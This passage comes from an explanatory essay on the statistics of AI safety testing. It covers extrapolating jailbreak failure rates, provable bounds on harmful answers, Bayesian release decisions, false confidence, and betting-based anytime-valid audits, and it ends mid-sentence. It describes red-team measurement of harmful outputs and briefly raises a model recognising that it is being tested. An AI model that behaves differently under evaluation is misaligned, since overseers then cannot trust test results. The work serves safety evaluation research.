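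The riskiest prompt is not the only concern, because small risks add up. If n prompts have failure rates p₁, …, pₙ and each receives one answer, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure and each is answered once, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, by sampling failure rates from the test results and the extended line.

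They tested the method on Claude models of the time, with prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence of harmful information, because calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes little computation. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For the riskiest prompt, across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the forecast was that close 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

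These results depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The results also depend on the fitted line staying straight beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail almost every time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the fitted line is the same as if the phrase were harmless, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about two of them.

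Angell and colleagues combined the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate the failure rates and extreme value theory to forecast the worst ones. They fitted the forecast to 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and it predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This design made the prompts used for fitting resemble the ones that stood in for future prompts.

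Extreme-value forecasting produces an estimate without a measure of its uncertainty, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. Their experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but checking this would require generating that many.

### Adding up the harmful answers found

Nazeri and colleagues bound the failure rate only from below, so they need no assumption about unseen answers. Their method searches for harmful answers to a prompt, computes the exact probability of each one and adds these probabilities. Since the model gives only one answer at a time, its failure rate on that prompt must be at least this sum. If a search finds three harmful answers with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in 10 million, the failure rate is at least 7 in 10 million.

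The proof holds however the tester finds the answers. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with the model's internal activity, but poor guidance would only make the bound less useful. The search can also stop partway through an answer that is already harmful. Every continuation then counts as harmful too, so the tester adds the probability of the text generated so far.

The search's lower bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method about 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate ran from 0 to 0.052. The search established that the rate was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Neither method shows where the true rate lies between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. On a similar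 prompt, the search's lower bound for Phi-4 was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true rate, a million uses a day would produce about one failure every 120,000 years.

A low bound of this kind is not evidence of safety, because the sum leaves out every harmful answer that the search did not find. If the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, and a bound of zero holds for any model. The bound is also certain only for what the detector counts as harmful. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the detector counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three programs, even if the name came after a warning that such hacking is illegal.

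To prove that a model is safe, a tester has to account for its harmless answers as well as its harmful ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores a model's possible answers in order of probability and sorts them into harmless, harmful and unresolved. The failure rate is at least the total probability of the harmful answers, and at most that total plus the probability of the unresolved ones. Both bounds are certain, and they can only move closer together as the search continues.

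The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the search continues. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if its failure rate was provably no more than 10%, and limited answers in their toxicity test to 32 tokens. Of 300 prompts, they proved 142 safe and 54 unsafe for the model Qwen3-4B, and could not decide the other 104. On average, 22% of the probability remained unresolved when the search ended. Proving a failure rate below one in 1,000 would require showing that more than 99.9% of the probability belongs to harmless answers. This is impractical for answers of ordinary length, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

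These certainties apply to single prompts. To draw a conclusion about a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 at random and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number proved unsafe. In a test for leaks of private email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the population were unsafe for each of five models. This conclusion is a coverage guarantee, and the 1/n limit applies here too, with n now the number of prompts.

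### Estimates from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set a more ambitious goal in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). It wanted to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from the structure of the network, without finding any input that causes one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

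The estimate relies on the assumption that the three conditions are independent, rather than on data about how often they occur together. If a situation that arises once in a billion uses causes all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would almost certainly include no such case, so researchers have to find the connection by analyzing the network.

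The 2024 proposal described a similar problem in one of its methods, which models a network layer by layer. If a network computes the same yes-or-no value twice and compares the results, they always agree. But the method can treat the results as two unrelated coin flips and put the probability of agreement at 50%.

At that time, the researchers had not beaten importance sampling in their experiments. They have since concentrated on matching ordinary random sampling on much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for wide networks with random weights. The method estimates their average output without running them, but its good guarantees hold only before training. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, matching random sampling on a trained model with just 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.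 Such methods produce estimates, and no one can yet compute one for a language model in use.

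## What a Bayesian posterior promises

A Bayesian posterior gives a probability that a particular model is safe, which a frequentist bound does not. The same calculation also gives an expected number of failures after release. Both results depend on a prior that someone has to choose.

### From clean tests to a forecast

Analysts usually write the prior for a failure rate as a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of seeing k failures in n independent tests is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two expressions gives another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so analysts can update the prior by adding the number of failures to a and the number of passes to b.

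The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). After 3,000 tests without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 3001), which gives the earlier figure of 95.03% for the probability that the failure rate is below 0.001. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the posterior would be Beta(2, 3000), and that probability would be 80%.

The mean of the posterior is also the probability that the next use fails. After n clean tests it is 1/(n + 2), so the next use goes well with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the use after that goes well with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of m such fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of no failure in m further uses is therefore

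(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 3,000 uses are also clean is about 50%. It is 95% for the next 157 uses and 0.3% for the next million. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of a million clean uses would need about 19 million clean tests.

The developer can thus use the same posterior to report a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 and a 99.7% probability of at least one failure in the first million uses. The expected number of failures in those uses is about 333. Someone deciding whether to release the system probably cares more about the second probability, which safety reports seldom include.

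The 0.3% comes almost entirely from the possibility that the failure rate is below five in a million, which has a posterior probability of only 1.5%. Three thousand tests are too few to distinguish between rates this low, so a prior with more weight near zero would give a very different forecast.

### How far a clean result can move belief

When there are only two hypotheses, Bayes's rule has a simple form:

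odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Kaur compares an elevated failure rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The odds are those of the elevated rate against the acceptable one. A clean result in n tests has the likelihood ratio

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1−r)).

np(1 − r) is the expected number of failures at the elevated rate minus the expected number at the acceptable rate. With 3,000 tests and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, those numbers are 3 and 1.5, and the likelihood ratio is about 0.22. An analyst who began with even odds now gives the elevated rate a probability of 18%.

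Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds on a fixed testing budget. A clean result reaches the ceiling in the direction of safety, because any failure would make the model look worse. Relabelling or aggregating the results afterwards cannot raise it. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur's figures give these factors when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

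| Elevated failure rate | Factor on the odds of the elevated rate after a clean result | Factor after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.00001 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A factor of 1 means no evidence, and the factor for a clean result gets closer to 1 as the failure gets rarer. At an elevated rate of 0.00001, the analyst should expect 0.005 failures from the worse model and 0.003 from the better one. Both models will almost certainly pass, so passing hardly distinguishes them. Even against a model that never fails, 520 clean answers would shift the odds by only about 5% at a rate of 0.0001.

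In the first two rows, a single failure is evidence for the safer model. At a rate of 0.01, the worse model should fail about 5.2 times and the better one 2.6 times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. As failures get rarer, the single failure becomes the stronger evidence. Kaur puts the crossing point at a rate of about 0.0013 for 520 prompts. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 100,000 prompts it is about 0.000007.

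One failure at most doubles the odds here because the two rates differ only by a factor of two. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the elevated one, a single failure could multiply the odds by nearly 100. A failure is also much stronger evidence that the model can produce the harm at all. When failures are rare, a clean test is almost no evidence that it can't.

Better attacks raise the ceiling faster than more prompts do. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a given model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that at a rate of 0.001. But if the team would break 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. To learn how often an attack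 breaks dangerous models, a laboratory has to try it on a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them.

### How much evidence justifies a release

A probability of danger can go straight into a decision. Let the loss ratio L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger are below 1/L, which means that the likelihood ratio has to be at most

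1/(L × prior odds).

Kaur considers a regulator who judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. The likelihood ratio then has to be 0.01 or less. To reach that ratio, the developer needs 915 clean tests if the elevated rate is 0.01, 9,204 if it is 0.001 and 92,097 if it is 0.0001.

The 3,000 clean tests are far too few to justify release when the dangerous failure rate is 0.001. With an 18% probability of danger, the expected loss from release is about 18 times the loss from a delay, while the expected loss from waiting is 0.82 times the loss from a delay. Yet under a uniform prior, the same tests gave a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is below 0.001. That prior puts nearly all the dangerous possibilities far above 0.001, where clean tests easily rule them out. In Kaur's comparison, the only dangerous possibility is a rate of exactly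 0.001, which is hard to tell from 0.0005.

The number of tests needed grows more slowly with the stakes than with the rarity of the failure. Multiplying the loss ratio by ten adds about 4,600 tests at a rate of 0.001, whereas making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number of tests by ten. The prior odds work in the same way as the loss ratio. If the regulator initially considers the acceptable rate ten times as likely as the elevated one, 4,602 clean tests are enough.

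### What a Bayesian expects of the forecasts

Other people can rely on an analyst's probabilities only if those probabilities are calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian always expects their own probabilities to be calibrated.

Each day, Dawid's forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster starts from a prior over all possible sequences of weather and updates it on everything observed so far. A checker picks certain days, such as those with a forecast near 30%. The checker may use any information available before a day begins, but not that day's weather. If the checker picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will converge to the average forecast for those days.

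The proof treats each day's outcome minus its forecast as the winnings from a bet. Each bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, and the average winnings go to zero over a long run of small fair bets.

Dawid saw this as a problem for Bayesian theory. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster has to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, however bad the record becomes. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster who notices this and starts saying 20% instead is incoherent, because the original prior already accounted for the whole record. Dawid concluded that people should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and replace them when they fail.

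In a comment published with the article, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee accuracy. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem concerns an infinite future, so no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict it.

The result of checking a safety forecast also depends on which uses are checked. An analyst with a uniform prior who treats uses as independent will forecast a failure with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r failures in n uses. If the overall failure rate converges, these forecasts will match it in the long run. But suppose that users who find a way to trigger a failure tend to repeat it. Then the failure rate in uses just after a failure will be much higher than the forecast, and someone who checks only those uses will find the error.

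The forecaster's certainty can also be completely wrong. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no prior gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of events. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a simple case in which an event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 0.5. Forecasters can avoid this problem by randomising their forecasts, a result from the betting approach. Unlike the weather, an attacker can react to forecasts, and one who reads a safety report and concentrates on the harms it rates as unlikely would come close to Oakes's example.

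### Calibration and one-in-a-million events

A forecaster needs to see outcomes to become calibrated, and catastrophic failures provide very few. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who learns every outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the forecaster expects to be calibrated only if a further condition holds.

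A good record on common events does not show that a developer's forecasts of very rare events are accurate. Suppose a developer's forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50% have all proved accurate over thousands of events. The developer also gives each of 1,000 unrelated catastrophes a probability of one in a million, and none of them occurs. If the true probability of each were one in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million such forecasts, with no catastrophe, to show with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than one in a million.

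The record on common events is some evidence of the developer's judgement, and a developer who forecast those events badly would deserve little trust on rarer ones. But Dawid's theorem applies to a class of forecasts only if that class keeps growing, and even then it guarantees calibration only according to the forecaster's own probabilities. The two kinds of forecast may also rely on very different methods. A developer can estimate a 1% failure rate by counting failures, but an estimate of one in a million usually depends on a prior or on a model of how failures arise.

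### Satellites and false confidence

A more recent criticism came from the field of satellite collision avoidance. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studied how operators use noisy tracking data to calculate the probability that two objects in orbit will collide.

Suppose a collision occurs if the centres of two satellites pass within 10 metres of each other, and the tracking data put the miss distance at exactly zero. The usual calculation has a flat prior, which treats all relative positions as equally plausible. The posterior is then a two-dimensional bell curve around the measured position, and the probability of a collision is

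1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)),

where R is 10 metres and σ is the standard error of the tracking data in each direction. At σ = 5 metres, the probability is 86%. It falls to 39% at 10 metres, to 0.5% at 100 metres and to 0.005% at one kilometre.

Worse data therefore make the satellites look safer, an effect that specialists call probability dilution. A measured miss distance of zero is the most alarming result possible, so with an error of 100 metres, no measurement could bring the probability of safety below 99.5%. Balch and colleagues found that once the error exceeds about 34 times the combined size of the satellites, the computed probability of collision can never reach the alarm level they took from NASA practice. With errors that large, an operator who relied on that level would get no warning of a direct hit.

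The false confidence theorem generalises the example. For any true value of an unknown quantity and any posterior with a bounded density, there is a false claim about the quantity that will receive a posterior probability of at least, say, 99% in at least 99% of possible data sets. Both percentages can be as close to 100% as one likes. One such claim is that the true value lies outside a very small region that in fact contains it. Because the density is bounded, a small enough region gets almost no probability, so the false claim gets nearly all the probability. The theorem applies to any method that spreads a total probability of 1 over the possibilities, because probability withheld from one claim must go to its opposite. Such a method cannot give low support to both "collision" and "no collision" when the data are too poor to support either.

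Many of these false claims are trivial, such as the claim that a failure rate is not exactly 0.000731. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) looked for cases that matter in practice and found the extreme ones among non-linear combinations of several unknowns. In one simulation, the unknown was the ratio of two averages, and its true value was 10. Even with 100 noisy observations of each, the posterior gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of 5% or less in more than 80% of the data sets.

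The claim "the failure rate is below 0.001" is not of this kind. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the claim is false, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior will give it a probability of 95% or more only when all 3,000 tests are clean, which happens about 5% of the time. False assurance is more likely when a claim combines many uncertain parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten conditions, and an analyst who knows nothing about them gives each a probability of one half and treats them as independent. Without any testing, the analyst computes a probability of catastrophe of 1/1,024, just below one in 1,000. Learning that five of the conditions hold would raise it to 1/32.

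### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can reply that the satellite calculation is correct for the question it addresses. If 10,000 encounters each have a measured miss distance of zero and an error of 100 metres, and the prior describes the real mix of encounters, about 50 will end in a collision, matching the computed 0.5%. The theorem holds the truth fixed, so it applies only to those 50, for which a low probability is bound to look wrong.

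In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019), Martin, who proved the theorem with two coauthors, largely accepts this. Martin agrees that false confidence is no concern when the prior expresses genuine information, but adds that the assurance is only as meaningful as the prior. The disagreement is mostly about cases where nobody has such information and analysts use a default prior instead. Martin worries that people may then use the posterior to answer any question they like, without knowing which answers are unreliable.

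The second part of the reply is that even a low probability of collision can justify moving the satellite. If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as an evasive manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre would prevent it, the operator should move the satellite at any probability above 0.1%. The probability is above that threshold when the error is 100 metres. When the error is one kilometre, the probability falls below even this threshold, and it may be sensible for the operator to pay for better tracking before deciding.

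Satellite operators still use the probability of collision, although they recognise its weakness. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, written for NASA's programme, Hejduk, Snow and Newman say the measure is widely accepted but can create a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2020) notes that sophisticated assessors know about this effect, and proposes a frequentist method that avoids it.

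A frequentist can start from the hypothesis that the satellites will collide and ask whether the data rule it out. If the data are too poor to do so, the warning stays on. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large NASA data set and derived a theoretical relationship between them. The usual collision probability is systematically lower than the significance probability from a test of the miss distance. In the 10,000 imaginary encounters, the cautious approach would catch nearly all of the 50 collisions but also lead to about 9,950 unnecessary manoeuvres.

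For an AI model, the same choice determines who bears the burden of weak evidence. If the rule presumes that the model is dangerous, a developer with weak tests cannot release it. Under a Bayesian rule, weak tests barely move the regulator from the prior, so a developer with a favourable prior gains little from testing well. A regulator can reduce that problem by fixing the prior and the loss ratio before seeing any results. Kaur's reporting template would require developers to state both.

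### Evidence of different kinds

Safety decisions seldom rest on one test. A developer may have benchmark results, red-team reports, studies of the model's internals and the opinions of security experts. A Bayesian can use all of this evidence, because each piece enters the calculation through a likelihood ratio. Frequentist coverage applies to a defined sampling procedure, which an expert's opinion lacks.

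Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks for this purpose. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. They break the risk into measurable parts, then combine these into an overall estimate that analysts can update as evidence arrives. They find that many current industry thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about actual harm.

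In the simplest case, combining evidence means multiplying likelihood ratios. The 3,000 clean tests reduced the odds of an elevated failure rate to 0.22. Suppose the red team described above then attacks the model and fails. This divides the odds by nine, to about 0.025, or a 2.4% probability of danger. The regulator with a loss ratio of 100 should still refuse the release, because the odds are above the limit of 0.01. If a second team with the same abilities also fails, the odds drop to about 0.003 and the regulator should accept.

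This multiplication is valid only if the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. If both teams use the same tricks, the second failure adds little to the first. If the model recognises that it is being tested, all three results may have that one cause, and Kaur argues that their total value as evidence is then limited by what that cause can reveal. Kaur leaves open how to calculate ceilings for evidence such as interpretability findings or expert judgement, and how to add them up across different kinds of evidence. Until someone works this out, an analyst who puts such evidence into a network has to supply its likelihood ratios by judgement.

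## Testing by betting and game-theoretic probability

Game-theoretic probability treats a probability as the price of a bet. The idea goes back to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the prize of an unfinished contest. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) illustrates their methods with a best-of-three match for $100 in which one player, Alexa, has lost the first game. Fermat's method counts the four ways the other two games could go. Alexa takes the prize in one of them, so her share is $25. In Pascal's method, someone with $25 bets it all at even odds on Alexa winning the second game and, if she does, bets the resulting $50 on her winning the third. This produces $100 if Alexa takes the prize and nothing otherwise, so a claim on the prize is worth $25.

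In game-theoretic probability, the probability of an event is the smallest capital with which a bettor can start and be sure of reaching 1 if the event happens, without ever going into debt. If Alexa's probability of winning a match is 1/4, a bettor who starts with 1 can reach 4 if she wins. The less likely an event is at the stated odds, the more a bet on it can multiply the bettor's capital, so a large gain is evidence against the odds.

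### The game

Shafer and Vovk's game has three players, called Forecaster, Sceptic and Reality. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, set it out for events that either happen or don't. Sceptic starts with a capital K₀ of 1, and each round has four moves:

1. Reality announces any background information, such as the next prompt.
2. Forecaster announces a probability pₙ that the event will happen.
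3. Sceptic chooses a stake sₙ, which can be positive or negative.
4. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Sceptic's capital then changes to

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

If the forecast is 0.3 and the stake is 10, Sceptic pays 3 for a ticket that returns 10 if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet that it won't. All players see every earlier move. Sceptic may use any strategy that keeps the capital from falling below zero, whatever the other players do. The outcomes need not come from a random process. Sceptic's capital measures how badly the forecasts have fitted the outcomes.

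In a safety test, the tester plays Sceptic, the hypothesis under test supplies Forecaster's odds, and the scored answers are Reality's moves. To test the hypothesis "the model fails in at least one use in 1,000", the tester bets that answers will not be failures, at the odds for a failure rate of 0.001.

### Why a large gain is unlikely if the hypothesis is true

If the hypothesis is true, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This result, Ville's inequality, has a short proof.

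Suppose the bettor stops betting once their capital reaches 20. No bet was better than fair, so the bettor's expected capital after n rounds is at most 1. Let π be the probability that the capital has reached 20 by then. The bettor holds at least 20 with probability π and at least 0 otherwise, so the expected capital is at least 20π. Therefore 20π ≤ 1, and π is at most 5%. This limit holds for every n, so it also applies to the probability of ever reaching 20. By the same argument, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

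The proof depends on the ban on debt. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss and eventually come out ahead, even at fair odds, so a profit would not be evidence against the odds. With a capital of 1,023 and a first stake of 1, the same gambler can cover only ten losses in a row. On a fair coin, the gambler wins 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses all 1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so the expected gain is zero.

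*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked the limit on a program that certifies the reliability of AI agents. The hypothesis was that an agent succeeds in at most 80% of its tasks, and the simulated agents succeeded in exactly 80%. In 8,000 runs of 500 tasks each, the capital reached 20 in at most 4.71% of runs at any of the six staking levels.

Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the capital, so a later loss does not cancel an earlier threshold crossing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that programmers mistakenly recalculate the result from the current capital. A tester whose capital reaches 20 and then falls to 2 can still reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, but the tester's e-value is now 2, because the highest capital reached is not itself an e-value.

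### A bet against one failure in 1,000

A bettor who stakes everything on every clean answer reaches 20 after 2,995 of them, but a single failure ends the test. A more cautious tester could stake 90% of the capital each time and keep 10% in reserve. A winning bet still returns 1/0.999 for each unit staked, so a clean answer multiplies the capital by

0.1 + 0.9/0.999 = 0.9999/0.999 ≈ 1.0009.

A failure leaves only the reserve and so multiplies the capital by 0.1.

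Both factors are likelihood ratios: the probability of the result if the failure rate is 0.0001, divided by its probability under the hypothesis. The ratio is 0.9999/0.999 for a clean answer and 0.0001/0.001 for a failure. Staking 90% is thus the same as betting that the true rate is 0.0001. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the likelihood ratio is the best bet when there is a single alternative, because it gives the capital the highest expected logarithmic growth if that alternative is true.

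If the true failure rate is p, the expected factor per test is about 1.0009 − 0.9009p. This is exactly 1 at p = 0.001 and less than 1 at any higher rate. The running capital is therefore an e-process for the whole hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 0.001.

The capital reaches 20 after 3,327 clean answers, 332 more than the all-or-nothing bettor needs, but the tester can continue after a failure. Recovering from one failure takes another 2,558 clean answers, so a tester who sees one passes after 5,884 clean answers in total. A test planned in advance to allow one failure needs only about 4,700. The betting test needs more because it lets the tester stop at any time.

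A model with a true failure rate of 0.0001 has a 72% chance of passing at test 3,327 without a failure. If a failure occurs first, the tester can continue, and the model will eventually pass. Passing takes about 4,470 tests on average. Under a fixed plan of 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, the same model would be permanently rejected 26% of the time. The 5% limit on false passes holds whatever share the tester stakes, although a badly chosen share can keep a safe model from ever passing.

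### Tests that depend on one another

Ville's inequality holds even if the tests are not independent, as long as each bet is fair or unfavorable to the bettor given everything that has happened so far. A tester can therefore read the earlier answers before choosing the next prompt, or switch to another kind of attack halfway through. The hypothesis must then be that every test has a probability of failure of at least 0.001, given the earlier results.

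Prompts that share a template can break this condition. Suppose one template in 1,000 makes the model fail every time and the others never do, so the overall failure rate is 0.001. A tester picks 134 templates at random and runs 25 prompts from each. Once one prompt from a template has passed, the other 24 cannot fail, but the tester is still paid at the odds for a 0.001 risk. There is an 87% chance that all 3,350 answers are clean and the tester's capital passes 20. The tester can avoid this by placing one bet per template, but would then need at least 3,327 templates for the capital to pass 20.

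A pass also applies only to the prompts in the test. If the tester responds to every failure by choosing easier prompts, the capital may reach 20 because the system is unlikely to fail on them. To support a claim about real use, the tester has to draw each new prompt from the deployment distribution, regardless of earlier results.

### Stopping and starting again

At a true failure rate of 0.001, the developer who ran fresh batches of 3,000 tests until one had no failures had about a 51% chance of a false pass within 14 attempts. A team that restarts its count as soon as it sees a failure runs the same risk with fewer tests.

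Most attempts end early, so the whole exercise takes fewer than 10,000 answers on average. The team may restart the count in good faith because it patches the model after each failure, but if the patches do nothing, the chance of a false pass is still 51%.

Keeping a single running capital prevents this, because the loss from every failure carries forward. Suppose the team sees two failures, each after 840 clean answers, and then 3,000 clean answers in a row. The team would count this as a pass, but a tester who staked 90% of the capital on each answer would hold 0.68, less than the starting capital of 1. However many attempts the team makes, the chance that this running capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

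Since the 1940s, statisticians have warned against ending data collection when the results look favorable, which one called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

Repeated checking also produces false findings in AI evaluation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), a paper on language-model leaderboards, simulated six models of equal ability and an evaluator who checked the results 200 times. Conventional methods gave a wrong ranking in 30–51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated checking. With a single planned check, the conventional methods erred less than 4% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons of game-playing agents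 with no true difference between them. An evaluator who stopped at the first favourable result claimed a difference in 61% of the comparisons, typically after 59 hands.

Methods that allow early stopping can also save work. On real benchmark data, *Rank Confidence Sequences* identified the top three of 395 models using 6.2% of the answers that a full evaluation would have needed. Most of the models were far from the top three, so their tests could end early.

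A tester can restart a test without exceeding the permitted error by dividing that error among the attempts in advance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does this for systems that keep machines within safe limits, where new tests allow certificates based on more recent data. Under its formula, a total error of 5% gives the first test a share of about 2.5%, the second 0.65% and the 14th 0.02%. Each attempt therefore needs stronger evidence than the one before. The first test must multiply its capital by about 41, the second by about 153 and the 14th by more than 4,600.

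### Audits that hunt for weaknesses

Many testers look for weak spots instead of sampling at random. They follow up on suspicious answers and stop when they have seen enough, often after 10 to 50 cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The auditor repeatedly picks a group, draws a case from it and bets on the result.

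The auditor bets against two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor bets that the chosen groups score below the threshold, and a large gain is evidence that the system has a weakness.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the search will settle on groups that score below the threshold and stay there. The auditor bets that the chosen groups meet the threshold, and a large gain means that the system has passed the audit.

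Betting against the auditor's hypothesis can begin only after the auditor has used the full budget of m cases, because until then the auditor might still find something. Zhou and colleagues prove that before that point, a test that remains valid at every stopping time can reject the hypothesis when it is false with probability no higher than the permitted error rate.

A pass therefore depends as much on the auditor as on the system. Strictly, it is evidence that the auditor was testing a group that met the threshold at least once after the budget ran out. It becomes evidence that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failure mode if one existed, and only as the budget grows without limit. In the experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed a weakness the researchers had built in, and then frequently passed the system.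 Better auditors needed many more cases to pass a system that had no failure mode, because they kept finding its weaker groups.

One set of experiments used science questions and simulated a system that was worse at chemistry. An auditor that already knew which questions were affected could demonstrate the weakness with 15 to 25 cases, while an adaptive auditor that had to learn this from earlier answers needed more. In another experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the categories with low agreement, even though it did not know what the categories were.

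With a threshold of 83%, an auditor who suspects the 58% category can bet on that rate. Every wrong answer multiplies the capital by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. If the suspicion is correct, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 20 answers, which is why so few cases can be enough.

These numbers don't apply to rare catastrophes. The failure modes in the experiments made up at least 5% of use, and the weak categories failed often. If the threshold were one failure in 1,000, an answer without a failure could multiply the capital by at most 1/0.999. A pass would then take at least 2,995 answers after the budget was spent, whatever search method was used. Adaptive audits reduce the number of answers needed to show that a system has a serious weakness, but not the number needed to show that very rare failures are absent.

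### Forecasts that no sceptic can beat

So far Sceptic has tested a fixed hypothesis, but Forecaster can also change the probabilities from round to round. As long as Sceptic's stake depends smoothly on the forecast, Forecaster can then prevent Sceptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. Vovk and colleagues call this approach to calibration defensive forecasting.

Before each forecast, Sceptic has to say what the stake S(p) will be for every possible forecast p. Forecaster then does one of three things:

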